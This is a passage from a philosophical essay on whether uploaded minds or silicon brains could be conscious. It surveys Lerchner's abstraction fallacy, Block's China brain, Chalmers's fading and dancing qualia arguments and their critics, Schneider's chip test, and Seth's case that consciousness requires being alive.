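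Tim Maudlin raised this kind of problem in 1989, and Bishop has used a similar one to argue that no computer is conscious merely because of its program. Functionalists can answer that the idle parts were physically real and affected how the machine would have responded to other inputs, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Even so, it is strange for an experience to depend on circuits that did nothing while it lasted.

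### Lerchner's argument

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that no definition of implementation can get rid of the observer. His "abstraction fallacy" is the mistake of treating a computational description of a physical process as though it were the process. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Physical processes contain no symbols. They count as computation only when someone has sorted their states into a finite alphabet and given the letters a meaning.
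2. Only an agent that already has experiences can do this.
3. Computation therefore presupposes experience and cannot be its source.
4. In any case, the meaning of a symbol has no physical effects. Only the physical state that carries it does.
5. So running a program cannot produce experience, however complex the program is.

Lerchner calls the agent in the second step the *mapmaker*. He means a whole organism, not a little observer inside the head. He accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage by itself, but he thinks the mapmaker counts that voltage as a "1".

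He illustrates the first step with a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. One person might read the series as a melody, a second as the same melody backwards, and a third as share prices. Nothing in the voltages makes any of these readings the correct one.

A simpler example is a circuit with two inputs whose output is high only if both inputs are high:

| Voltages in → voltage out | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
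|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The same circuit computes the logical operation "and" in the middle column and "or" in the right-hand column. Lerchner is right that physics doesn't determine which one it computes. But the left-hand column is the same under both readings, and it already contains the pattern of causes and effects that functionalists say consciousness depends on. Their view doesn't require anyone to decide which operation the circuit is computing.

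### Does the pattern itself need a mapmaker?

Piccinini argues in his mechanistic account of computation that a system computes by manipulating states that its own parts distinguish, whether or not those states mean anything. Lerchner replies that this account still needs a mapmaker, because someone has to group continuous voltages into a finite set of symbols. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but the programmer counts both voltages as the same symbol.

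The programmer can't group voltages arbitrarily, though. Engineers build circuits so that every voltage within a certain range has the same effect on the next component. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts both fall within that range, the difference doesn't change what the circuit does next, and anyone who grouped the voltages differently would make bad predictions about it. Axons behave similarly, because a spike travels at full size whether the voltage passed the threshold by a little or a lot, and neuroscientists still regard spikes as real events in the brain.

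Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner on this point. They accept that a good model has to match the real mechanism, but they argue that this only narrows the choice of description, because someone still has to decide which states to distinguish and where the system ends. Boundaries are the harder problem for functionalists. An engineer can include or exclude a computer's power supply as convenient, but whether a thing is conscious presumably doesn't depend on convenience. For this reason, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma require more than implementation. The states must also be causal distinctions that the machine makes by itself.

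### The other premises

Lerchner supports the second step with a theory of concepts, in which a person acquires the concept "red" by encountering many red things and extracting what the experiences have in common. Software can also group similar images together, but Lerchner says it finds only a statistical cluster, because it has no experience of red for the concept to be about. In a commentary on the paper, Alex Bogdan objects that this assumes that having a concept requires consciousness, which comes close to settling the matter by definition. An upload would sort red things from green ones using a model of the same mechanisms as the original, but the argument was supposed to establish whether it would also experience red.

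The third step would not exclude a conscious upload even if the first two were correct. Lerchner thinks functionalists have the order backwards when they suppose that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. He says consciousness comes directly from physics, and conscious beings form concepts and then invent computation. But if computation requires a mapmaker, the people who built an upload would be its mapmakers, since they would already be conscious and would supply whatever alphabet it needed. At most, it follows that the first conscious beings were not computers.

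Lerchner supports the fourth step by saying that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. The machine would do the same if its symbols referred to nothing. That is true, but the sodium channels in a neuron also open because of a voltage.

Lerchner avoids this problem in the brain by saying that experience is itself a physical process, so it has physical effects. When someone says "I am in pain", the pain helps to move the air. A functionalist can likewise say that an upload's pain would be a physical process in the computer, organized in the right way, and would help to produce the upload's words. Lerchner rejects this because he thinks the organization is only a description of the computer, which is the claim his argument started from.

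The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that computation exists only as a description. If "computation" means symbols with assigned meanings, Lerchner has a strong case that it depends on people, but functionalists need not claim that assigned meanings produce experience. They do claim that the causal pattern among a machine's states produces it, and Lerchner hasn't shown that this pattern needs a mapmaker. Classifying the pattern as a computation may take a person, but the pattern could exist without one, just as whales were mammals long before there were people to classify them.

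Lerchner also anticipates the objection, made by some functionalists, that consciousness might emerge from complex computation as wetness emerges from many water molecules. He replies that wetness emerges from what the molecules physically do, and that making a description more complicated does not turn it into a physical process. This reply works against anyone who relies on complexity alone, but the argument for uploads relies on a *particular* organization, copied from a conscious brain.

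The other objection is that a robot body would connect the program to the world. Lerchner agrees that this could link its symbols to real objects. But the sensors turn heat and light into numbers before the program receives them, and a weather model does not become the atmosphere when someone connects it to live instruments. Like Searle's answer about the camera, this shows that a body is not enough to turn a simulation into the thing it simulates, but it gives no independent reason to think the program lacked experience before it had a body.

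### Whether the argument depends on biology

*The Abstraction Fallacy* states in its abstract that its argument does not rely on "biological exclusivity". Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical processes. If a chip running an upload were conscious, he says, that would be because of what the chip was made of, and it would be conscious whatever program it ran.

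Lerchner doesn't mention cells in his negative argument. If all computation depends on a mapmaker, then so does computation in neurons, and he explicitly includes analog and quantum computers as well as digital ones. But he describes what produces experience in terms of living things. He calls the mapmaker "metabolically vulnerable" and says that replacing neurons with silicon chips would remove the metabolic substrate that experience requires. These claims need separate support. Without an account of which physical processes produce experience, he can say that a program isn't enough to produce it, but not whether a particular computer has those processes.

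### Jaeger's case against uploading

The biologist Johannes Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth*, accuses believers in uploading of the same fallacy. He credits the idea to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who called the fallacy "misplaced concreteness" in 1925. Jaeger presented the argument in a talk in Vienna in February 2026, and Flux published it as *The myth of mind uploading*.

Jaeger argues that anyone who wants to upload a mind has to assume that it can be separated from its material and is therefore an abstract pattern that follows rules. But he says scientists arrive at such patterns by leaving out most of what cells and tissues do, so the pattern is only a map of the living brain. He concludes that a copy of someone's consciousness in the cloud would be "just a simulation".

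Unlike Lerchner, Jaeger supports this with a theory of how organisms work. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, and people have to supply both. A cell, by contrast, makes and maintains its own parts through processes that could not exist without one another. Its proteins can fold into shape only if the fluid around them has the right acidity and salt concentration. Other proteins, embedded in the cell's membrane, keep the fluid that way by moving substances in and out. Metabolism makes the proteins and the membrane, and it depends on folded proteins.

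Jaeger follows the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen in concluding that nobody can list in advance everything a cell might do. A program could therefore reproduce some of a cell's possible behaviour, but never all of it. Jaeger uses this mainly to argue against the thought experiment in which artificial devices replace neurons one at a time. It would also be a problem for an upload, because a neuron might do something that its model could not.

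Mutual dependence alone doesn't prevent simulation, however. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the voltage depends on the ion channels and the channels depend on the voltage, and a computer can solve for both. Jaeger would answer that the processes in a cell create one another, whereas the variables in these equations only regulate one another. But a simulation of the cell's molecules would not need a list of the cell's functions. If the molecules obeyed laws a computer could calculate, the simulation would calculate what they did next, and new functions would appear in it as they do in the cell.

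Jaeger insists that living things obey all the known laws of physics, but he says these laws constrain what organisms do without determining it, because so much depends on history and context. However, an organism's history affects it through physical traces, and a detailed enough simulation would include those traces and the organism's surroundings. To rule out such a simulation, Jaeger would have to show that organisms depart from what physics predicts in some way that chance can't explain, and he hasn't. His argument is much stronger as a warning about simplified models, which may leave out the process that would have produced a new function.

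He doesn't think minds require our particular chemistry. Some alien material might support one if it could build and maintain itself as cells do, but he thinks present-day electronics is probably too rigid for that.

A critic can reject all these arguments about maps, accept that the computer computes in its own right, and still doubt that an upload would be conscious, by denying that computing is enough for experience. Piccinini thinks that physical systems can compute without anyone to interpret them, but in *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021) he finds it implausible that people could build realistic simulations of human brains, or that such simulations would have conscious minds like the originals. He also denies that the original person would survive uploading.

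## Replacing neurons one at a time, and what the person would report

Functionalists have to show that a brain's pattern of causes and effects is enough for experience, whatever has the pattern. One thought experiment casts doubt on this claim by imagining a crowd of people acting out the pattern, since it is hard to believe that the crowd would feel anything. Another supports the claim. In it, surgeons swap a person's neurons for chips one at a time, and it is hard to say when the person would stop feeling.

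### A nation acting as a brain

In *The China Brain*, Ned Block (1978) starts with a body that looks human but has a team of little men in its head instead of a brain. Lights show the men what the sense organs are picking up, buttons move the muscles, and a card on the wall shows which state the system is in. The team follows a machine table, which lists the next output and state for every combination of state and input. Each man handles one entry. For example, when the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". If the table accurately describes a particular person, the body will behave as that person would.

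Block then imagines a billion people in China doing this work, each with a two-way radio. Satellites display the state card to everyone, and for an hour the nation runs the body by remote control. A functionalist has to accept that the whole system is in pain when someone steps on the body's foot. Block doubts that the system feels anything. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument, using the philosophical term *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience.

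A billion people would be far too few to carry out the machine table. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the minimum at 10 to the power of 30 million. The table needs an entry for every combination of state and input, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Nobody can picture a crowd that size, so intuitions about it are weak evidence. The single card that represents the system's state is also a poor match for a brain, whose state is spread across billions of interacting parts.

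Both problems disappear if each person plays one neuron. That would take 86 billion people, about ten times the world's population, but the idea at least makes sense. It is no easier to believe that this crowd feels pain.

Block considered the objection that the nation would be too slow to hold a conversation. He replied that speed shouldn't matter, since we might meet creatures who seem motionless until we watch them in time-lapse film and find that they are talking to one another. A more serious objection is that brains don't seem likely to have experiences either. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) says it is just as counterintuitive that a mass of neurons should be conscious, yet brains are conscious. Block answers that we know from our own case that brains have experiences, but we know nothing like this about the nation. He concludes that functionalists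 need to give some positive reason to accept such a bizarre consequence.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers tried to supply that reason. He defends a principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has the same kind of experiences. The organization must be specified in enough detail to settle how the system would behave in any situation. He claims that the principle holds under the actual laws of nature, but grants that an unconscious duplicate involves no logical contradiction.

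His first argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same functional organization as a conscious person has no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into such a system by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips, each of which does exactly what the neuron did.
3. The organization stays the same throughout, so his behaviour does too, including everything he says about what he feels.
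4. He has experiences at the start and none at the end, so they must either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. They cannot plausibly vanish suddenly, because a single neuron would then make the difference between full experience and none.
6. They cannot plausibly fade, because a rational, conscious person would then be badly wrong about his own experience.
7. The supposition is therefore probably false, and the silicon system is conscious.

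At first, each chip needs tiny devices that turn chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, those chips can communicate directly, and by the end biochemistry plays no essential part in the brain's work. If glial cells matter to the brain's organization, the surgeons replace those too.

Chalmers supports step 5 by imagining surgeons who swap one neuron for its chip and back again, so that a whole field of experience disappears and returns. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that. In 2024, the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez proposed an equation in which the vividness of experience collapses once the number of active neurons drops below a critical value. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that they gave no reason to think experience obeys this equation. Even in their example,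 vividness passes through every value in between as it falls to zero, so it fades rather than jumps.

For step 6, Chalmers describes Joe, who is about halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, the noise of the crowd and his throbbing headache. If his experience has faded, he really sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He would then be wrong about nearly everything in his own experience, even though he reasons as well as anyone. People's experience also fades as they fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, whereas Joe can still tell apart every shade of red he could before.

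John Searle suggested a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In his version, as chips replace your neurons, you realize that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could form the new belief that you are going blind. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when you believed you could see, and Searle would hardly attribute the new belief to the chips. This seems right unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works, which is a much stranger view than the one Searle was defending.

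### Dancing qualia

The first argument doesn't show that Joe's experiences stay the *same*. Perhaps he would see blue where he used to see red, and he need not be wrong about anything except what other people see. Chalmers therefore added a second argument:

1. Suppose that replacing all the neurons would change red experiences into blue ones.
2. If surgeons replaced a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps would make a noticeable difference to experience.
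3. They could install the silicon circuit for that step beside the original neurons, with a switch to choose which of the two is connected to the rest of the brain.
4. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience, and flipping it back would restore it.
5. The organization is the same in both positions, so the person would notice nothing, even while staring at an apple and paying full attention.
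6. It is extremely implausible that someone could miss such a change, so the supposition is probably false.

Chalmers adds that the molecules in everyone's brain change constantly while the neurons keep functioning in the same way. If experience depended on the material as well as the organization, the colours we experience might be switching all the time without our noticing.

He concedes that the argument does not rule out that speed affects experience, because a circuit that runs at a different speed cannot take over from a neural one. It also does not rule out that a person's past affects experience, because no one can switch a person's past. The circuit also has to be fairly small, because replacing half the brain at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one.

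In 1995 Chalmers thought the switching argument was the more powerful one, but according to Mogensen he has since come to prefer the fading argument. Schwitzgebel (2010) objects to the switching argument in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, saying that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same in both positions, it is not absurd that introspection would miss a real change. A commenter on his post defended Chalmers by pointing out that he had claimed only that an unnoticed change was implausible, not inconceivable.

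Schwitzgebel's point is strong. To notice that red has turned to blue, a person has to compare what he sees now with what he remembers. The thought experiment guarantees that he will judge them the same, so he would notice no change whether or not his experience had changed. His failure to notice supports Chalmers's argument only if experience is always accompanied by the ability to notice it.

### Does the argument beg the question?

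Block thinks Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, sums up Block's objection that even if new hardware made no difference to behaviour, this would not show that experience had stayed the same, because that is the point at issue.

In a 2023 book, Block directed the complaint at step 6. Chalmers says Joe's mind is in good working order because it has the same organization as a normal one. Block replies that if Joe's experience has faded, the processes he uses to examine it are misfiring badly, and on a natural reading that counts as a malfunction. Defining good working order by organization alone assumes functionalism. Mogensen finds the objection understandable, though he agrees that something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

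Some real people are wrong about their own experience on this scale. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind after brain damage but insist they can see. Chalmers says these patients are no longer fully rational, whereas Joe shows no sign of confusion or making things up. That is a real difference, but Mogensen asks why an unnoticed loss of vision should be so much harder to accept in Joe when doctors have already seen it in patients.

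All the evidence that healthy people judge their experience accurately comes from people whose brains consist entirely of living cells, so we can't use it to separate the effects of biology from those of organization. Applying the rule to Joe therefore assumes that living cells make no difference to how reliable his judgments are, and a biological naturalist has no reason to grant this. But a critic who denies this assumption has to accept that someone could be awake, attentive and perfectly sensible, and still be wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers never claimed to have a proof, only to have shown that his opponents' position has more implausible consequences than they thought.

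### A brain that is only partly a brain

Mogensen offers critics a way to avoid that difficulty. He compares replacing the neurons to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue still counts as a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else or a fainter bronze of Aristotle.

Suppose, he says, that an experience *is* a certain pattern of activity across a brain, just as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clearly a pattern of *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, so he has no dim experience to be wrong about. His experience has neither faded in Chalmers's sense nor vanished at a particular neuron.

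One of the two controversial assumptions behind this reply is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to accept, but Mogensen points out that people evolved from single cells in small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life would be surprising.

The other is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Mogensen needs it because the surgeons might first replace all the neurons that handle vision. On a simpler biological view, Joe would then hear the crowd but see nothing, and he would be wrong in saying he could see. According to Mogensen, the remaining neurons produce conscious hearing only by taking part in a pattern that spans the whole brain. If it is indeterminate whether that pattern still counts as brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears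 anything.

That is a strange result for someone whose auditory system is unaltered. But Chalmers can't easily object, because he accepts a form of holism himself. Some critics of holism believe that activity within one small region can be conscious by itself. Mogensen notes that a person might well be unable to report such activity, so these critics also have reason to doubt that people always know what they are experiencing. Mogensen's paper gives biological naturalists a consistent account of the replacement, but no independent reason to think that living tissue matters.

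### Could anyone build the chips?

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate does not really make sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. If a chip responds a millisecond late, or two parallel processes slip slightly out of step, the system is doing something slightly different. He expects these differences to accumulate as the surgeons replace more neurons, so that behaviour changes too, at least in its fine timing. We would then have no compelling reason to believe that experience was unaffected.

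When Godfrey-Smith presented this in a talk, Chalmers referred him to a passage in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). It argues that a chip only has to respond within the range that the neuron's own noise allows, which is similar to Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through their own activity and never respond to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice. Comparing single responses would miss how these changes compound over time.

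Godfrey-Smith is right that the chips would have to learn and adapt as neurons do. But small differences are not enough to defeat the argument. Suppose Joe gives the same answers he would have given with his original neurons, but three milliseconds late. If he has almost no experience left, he is still almost completely wrong about it, and the delay doesn't explain why. Godfrey-Smith's objection works only if the chips fail badly enough to change what Joe says and does. In a 2016 paper, which the essay *Digital people* quotes at length, he claimed that people "must behave more and more differently" as the replacement goes on.

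Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives reasons to expect failures of this kind. Cao argues that multiple realizability, which is essentially the same claim as substrate flexibility, is much less likely than philosophers once assumed, because what a part of the brain does limits what it can be made of. A single substance often has several functions. Dopamine, for instance, helps animals learn from rewards and also affects blood flow in the brain. As long as the surrounding tissue is alive, a chip that replaced a dopamine neuron would have to release actual dopamine. Other chips would have to release nitric oxide or, if neurons really do fire extra spikes when they need to burn fuel, reproduce those spikes.

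Many kinds of molecule also pass from neuron to neuron through gap junctions. Block once listed this exchange among the mechanisms that might be hard to imitate in a small space and in real time, though he set the difficulty aside for the sake of argument. Speed is a separate problem. Parra compares a slow replacement to a self-driving car that correctly recognizes a pedestrian but takes seconds instead of milliseconds.

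Cao uses an idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt to explain why brains are so hard to alter piece by piece. A feature is *generatively entrenched* if many later features depend on it, so that changing it disrupts them all. For example, once a country has built its trains, platforms and tunnels to fit one railway gauge, it can hardly widen a single stretch of track. Cells had a metabolism long before any of them belonged to a brain, and evolution built neural signalling out of what was already there. The brain's ways of handling energy and information are therefore thoroughly intertwined, and a replacement part has to fit into both.

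Entrenchment makes it hard to swap one part at a time, but it gives less reason to think that no other material could have the whole organization. A country that replaces all its railway track at once can choose any gauge. Cao makes the wider claim that the organization itself, whose parts do many overlapping jobs, may rule out most other materials. She compares a silicon duplicate to a green one. Colour plays no part in how a brain works, but there may be no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate, even though being green would not in itself stop a brain from working.

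The standard reply is that a thought experiment only has to be possible in principle. Chalmers says, for example, that it would not matter if the skull had too little room for the chips. That answers objections about engineering, but Cao doubts that the laws of chemistry allow a silicon duplicate at all. Chalmers's principle, however, applies only to systems that share a brain's organization, so if no silicon system can share it, the principle is still true but covers no silicon systems. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle.

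Cao and Godfrey-Smith therefore question whether an upload would be faithful to the brain, rather than whether a faithful upload would be conscious. Godfrey-Smith also has a view about which features of nervous systems matter for consciousness, but his objection to replacement does not depend on it.

### From chips in a skull to a program on one computer

Unlike a replacement neuron, an upload does not have to work inside a living brain. It can calculate how dopamine would spread without releasing any, and if its surroundings are simulated too, it can run as slowly as it needs to. *Digital people* notes that Godfrey-Smith himself allows that a system built from scratch might simulate the brain's activities. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of matching living tissue part by part, but it also removes the gradual path from person to machine that made Chalmers's arguments persuasive.

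Chalmers describes a way to restore the step-by-step path. Tiny people replace the neurons one by one, until something like Block's nation is running the body. Then one of them takes over a neighbour's work as well as her own, keeping a written record of the state of each neuron she is responsible for. The merging continues until a single person does everything, using a huge stack of notes. Chalmers argues that if the notes and the worker preserve the causal organization, the system still has experiences, although the worker does not share them.

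The last stage closely resembles an ordinary computer running an upload. The processor corresponds to the worker, and the memory to the stack of notes. Anyone who thinks experience survived up to the nation stage but not to this one must again say whether it vanished suddenly or faded as workers took over each other's jobs.

The condition about causal organization is much easier to doubt here than it was for chips in a skull. When every neuron has its own chip, the chips act directly on one another, but when a single processor runs the whole simulation, the record of one neuron affects the record of another only when the processor reads the first and rewrites the second. A functionalist can say the dependence between the two neurons is the same, since changing the first record would still change the second. Others think these physical steps are what matters. For them, Chalmers's argument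 might support consciousness in a head full of chips but not in a program on one computer.

The program may also be impossible to run in practice. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A simulation that is possible in theory can still need more time and space than the laws of nature make available. How serious this problem is depends on how detailed the simulation must be, because tracking every molecule would take vastly more computation than simulating a network of spiking neurons.

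### What an upload's own testimony would prove

A faithful upload will say it is conscious if asked, because the original would have said so. Holden Karnofsky, whose *Most Important Century* blog series imagines a future full of uploads, treats this as a reason to believe the upload. He argues that it thinks just as he does and has access to the same facts, and asks what rational basis he could have for disagreeing if it concludes that it is conscious. *Digital people* calls this argument "parity of reasoning" and finds it more successful than the fading argument when applied to simulations, because an accurate simulation has the required organization by definition.

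Critics will deny that the upload has access to the same facts as the person. On their view, the person has a headache to report and the upload doesn't, though both are equally sure they have one. Someone dreaming may be as convinced that he is awake as someone who really is, but the two are not in the same position. Karnofsky's argument does show that the critics' view has an uncomfortable consequence. An unconscious copy of a critic would reject the idea that it was unconscious, for the same reasons the critic gives.

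An upload's claim to be in pain is much weaker evidence that it is conscious than it seems. Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely on the first view than on the second. Functionalists and biological naturalists both expect a faithful upload to say that it is in pain, so someone who thought the two views equally likely should still think so after hearing it.

Block made a related point about a system run by little men in the head. We normally explain a person's screams by pain, but we can explain this system's screams by the fact that someone designed it to imitate us.

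An actor can scream without having any of the processes that make an injured person scream, but an upload would scream because of a model of those processes. If it talked about its feelings without being trained to, simply because its makers had copied a brain, its reports would be real evidence that they had captured whatever makes people talk that way.

A sensible report from the upload would matter to anyone who expected the copy to fail. Suppose a scientist gives a probability of 50% to functionalism, 40% to the view that uploads would act normally but feel nothing, and 10% to the view that consciousness involves some uncomputable process without which no upload could talk sensibly about its feelings. If an upload does talk sensibly about its feelings, she can discard the last view, and the other two rise in proportion to about 56% and 44%. She is now slightly more confident in functionalism,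 but the odds between it and its main rival haven't changed.

A strange report would be more revealing than an ordinary one. If an upload said that colours now looked faded or that pain no longer bothered it, the model would have to differ from the original brain in some way. Its makers would know that they had made a mistake, but not whether the upload felt anything.

### The chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a chip test, in which surgeons replace a small part of a living person's brain, one that contributes to conscious experience, with a chip and ask the patient whether anything has changed. If the patient loses some form of experience and no chip of that kind ever restores it, this is a reason to think that the chip is made of the wrong material. If everything seems normal to her, this is a reason to think that such chips can support consciousness. The patient still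 has most of her own brain, so her report seems to deserve more trust than an upload's.

Chalmers had already imagined performing his switching experiment on himself. He said there was no point, because he knew he would report a constant shade of red. He thought the result would be hard to dispute, but his certainty about it reveals a flaw in the test. If the chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue it replaced, the patient will report no change, whether or not her experience has changed.

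A report of loss is also hard to interpret. If the patient says that her vision has gone, the chip must have altered the signals that reach the parts of her brain involved in speech, so it has not done the same job as the tissue it replaced. Silicon may be unable to support vision, or the engineers may have left something out. Repeated failures with ever better chips would support Cao and Godfrey-Smith, who doubt that chips can do what neurons do, but would not show that a chip that did the same job would lack experience.

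David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel called the difficulty an audience problem in a 2021 paper on Schneider's tests. The people who most need convincing suspect that silicon can produce the right words without the experience, so they have the same reason to distrust a patient whose words now depend partly on silicon. Most of those who would trust her report already believe that a chip could support consciousness.

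Some outcomes would still be informative. People with blindsight can often point to objects they say they cannot see. If patients with a visual chip reliably did the same, scientists would know that the chip supported accurate pointing but not whatever leads people to say they see. They could then look for differences between the chip's signals and those of healthy tissue. An improved chip might remove these differences, but a patient's report that she could see again would be just as open to doubt as before.

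## Whether consciousness requires being alive

Anyone who doubts a patient's report of her experience because part of her brain is now silicon should be able to say what living tissue has that a chip lacks. Biological naturalists answer that living things have to keep themselves alive, and that experience arises from this need. An upload might model every cell in a brain, but the computer running it would have no such need.

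### What counts as alive

The definitions of life in this debate are based on how a living thing is organized, not which elements it contains. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, uses the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. A cell has a membrane with a network of chemical reactions inside it. The reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients together so that the reactions can continue. The cell therefore keeps producing itself and separating itself from its surroundings, even as its molecules are replaced.

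Self-production alone is too weak a test. A chemical bubble whose membrane makes more membrane can pass it without anything like a metabolism inside. Thompson therefore adds *adaptivity*, meaning that the system registers whether it is nearing breakdown and acts to avoid it. Swimming bacteria do this. They keep going straight while the concentration of a nutrient rises, and when it falls, they tumble at random until they find a better direction.

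Living systems are also *precarious*, meaning that their processes run down once separated from the network that sustains them. Seth describes the same condition in terms of physics. A cell's molecules can form a disordered mush in far more ways than they can form a cell, so a cell stays alive only by constantly turning fuel into waste. The autopoietic definition does not include reproduction, but a rival theory by Tibor Gánti does, on the grounds that only life that lasted for generations could have become our ancestors.

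| System | Regulates its own condition | Makes its own parts | Decays if its processes stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server running an upload | Slightly, for example by controlling its fans | No | No |
| Robot | Possibly, for example by recharging and avoiding damage | No, on existing designs | No |
| Cell built from scratch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The contrast in the last column is not absolute, since clinics freeze embryos and thaw them years later. But an embryo needs special treatment to survive freezing, whereas anyone can switch a server off and start it again. Seth thinks a robot could have real needs for energy and repair, and so could regulate itself in a real though non-biological way, but could not have autopoiesis. Synthetic biology comes closest to making an artificial living thing, but so far its practitioners have modified existing cells instead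 of making new ones from raw chemicals.

### From perception to metabolism

Seth's positive case begins with a theory of perception called predictive processing. On this theory, the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses the difference between the signals it predicted and the signals it received, the *prediction error*, to improve the guess. In the simplest mathematical version,

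new guess = old guess + k × (signal − old guess)

where *k* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how precise the signal is compared with the old guess. Suppose the brain expects a body temperature of 37 °C, the signal indicates 38 °C, and the signal is three times as precise. Then *k* is ¾, and the new guess is 37.75 °C. Seth holds that we experience the content of such guesses, so he calls perception a "controlled hallucination".

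The brain can also remove an error by acting. If it expects 37 °C and the signal indicates 36 °C, it can keep the expectation as a target and make the body shiver until the signal changes. Seth argues that predictions about the inside of the body are mostly of this kind, and that emotions and moods are what these predictions feel like. This would explain why vision, which helps us find out what is there, presents objects in space, while emotion, which helps keep the body in order, presents things as going well or badly.

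Seth suggests that brains originally evolved prediction to keep bodies alive, and that this origin still shapes how we perceive the outside world. He also speculates that all our experiences may rest on a formless feeling of simply being alive.

The regulation extends beyond organs to individual neurons, which also maintain themselves. If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, some of a neuron's spikes protect it from its own metabolism. Seth concludes that a brain has no clear boundary between the process and the material that carries it out.

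He then approaches the same conclusion from physics, using the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An organism survives only in a narrow range of conditions, but it cannot directly measure how far it is sliding into disorder. It can, however, keep down a quantity called variational free energy, *F*, which depends on its sensory signals and its model of what causes them:

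F ≥ −ln p(s)

Here *p(s)* is the probability that the model assigns to the signals *s*, and −ln *p(s)* is their "surprise". A signal with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. If the model assigns high probability to survivable conditions, a body temperature of 30 °C has a high surprise. Because *F* is never lower than the surprise, an organism that keeps *F* low also keeps surprise low, and under standard assumptions it does this by reducing its prediction errors. On this account, a cell holds itself together and a brain perceives a face in the same kind of way, both by keeping *F* low.

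Seth goes further and suggests that the free energy in this formula and the thermodynamic free energy that drives metabolism are, in some physical sense, the same. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute what this means, as well as the larger claims made for the free energy principle. As one link between the two, he cites Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But this minimum is the same for a transistor as for a neuron at the same temperature, so the link it provides between inference and energy isn't specific to living things.

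If perception, emotion and metabolism form one continuous process, nobody could separate the conscious part and run it on other hardware. Seth concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense.

### From human consciousness to all consciousness

Most of this argument is about how consciousness works in humans and other animals. Seth distinguishes the epistemic claim that we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living things from the ontological claim that consciousness itself depends on living material. Only the ontological claim counts against an upload. A functionalist could accept the epistemic claim and add that a good upload must include the regulation of a body.

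Seth says that a necessary connection between life and consciousness becomes more plausible if features of life allow scientists to explain, predict and control features of experience. He compares this to how life came to seem less mysterious once biologists could explain what living things do.

This step in the argument is weak, because a good explanation of how something works in one case may not apply to others. A full account of human hearing must include the three small bones of the middle ear, but crickets hear without them. Seth also points out, correctly, that every known conscious system is alive, which is a fair reply to anyone who calls his view more speculative than computational functionalism. But every known conscious system also evolved on Earth and consists of cells with DNA, and we cannot tell from these examples which of these features matter for consciousness.

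*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* put Seth's article online in April 2025 and is publishing it with replies, several of which focus on this gap. A critical blog essay, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, quotes or summarizes some of them. Leonard Dung reduces Seth's case to this argument: only living systems can have some feature F, and F is necessary for consciousness, so only living systems can be conscious. Dung finds no good reason in the article to accept that any of the proposed features is necessary. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, also judges the case inconclusive.

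Matthias Michel adds that the features don't separate conscious states from unconscious ones. Sponges and yeast minimize free energy too, and people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask for an explicit test of whether the features occur only where there is consciousness.

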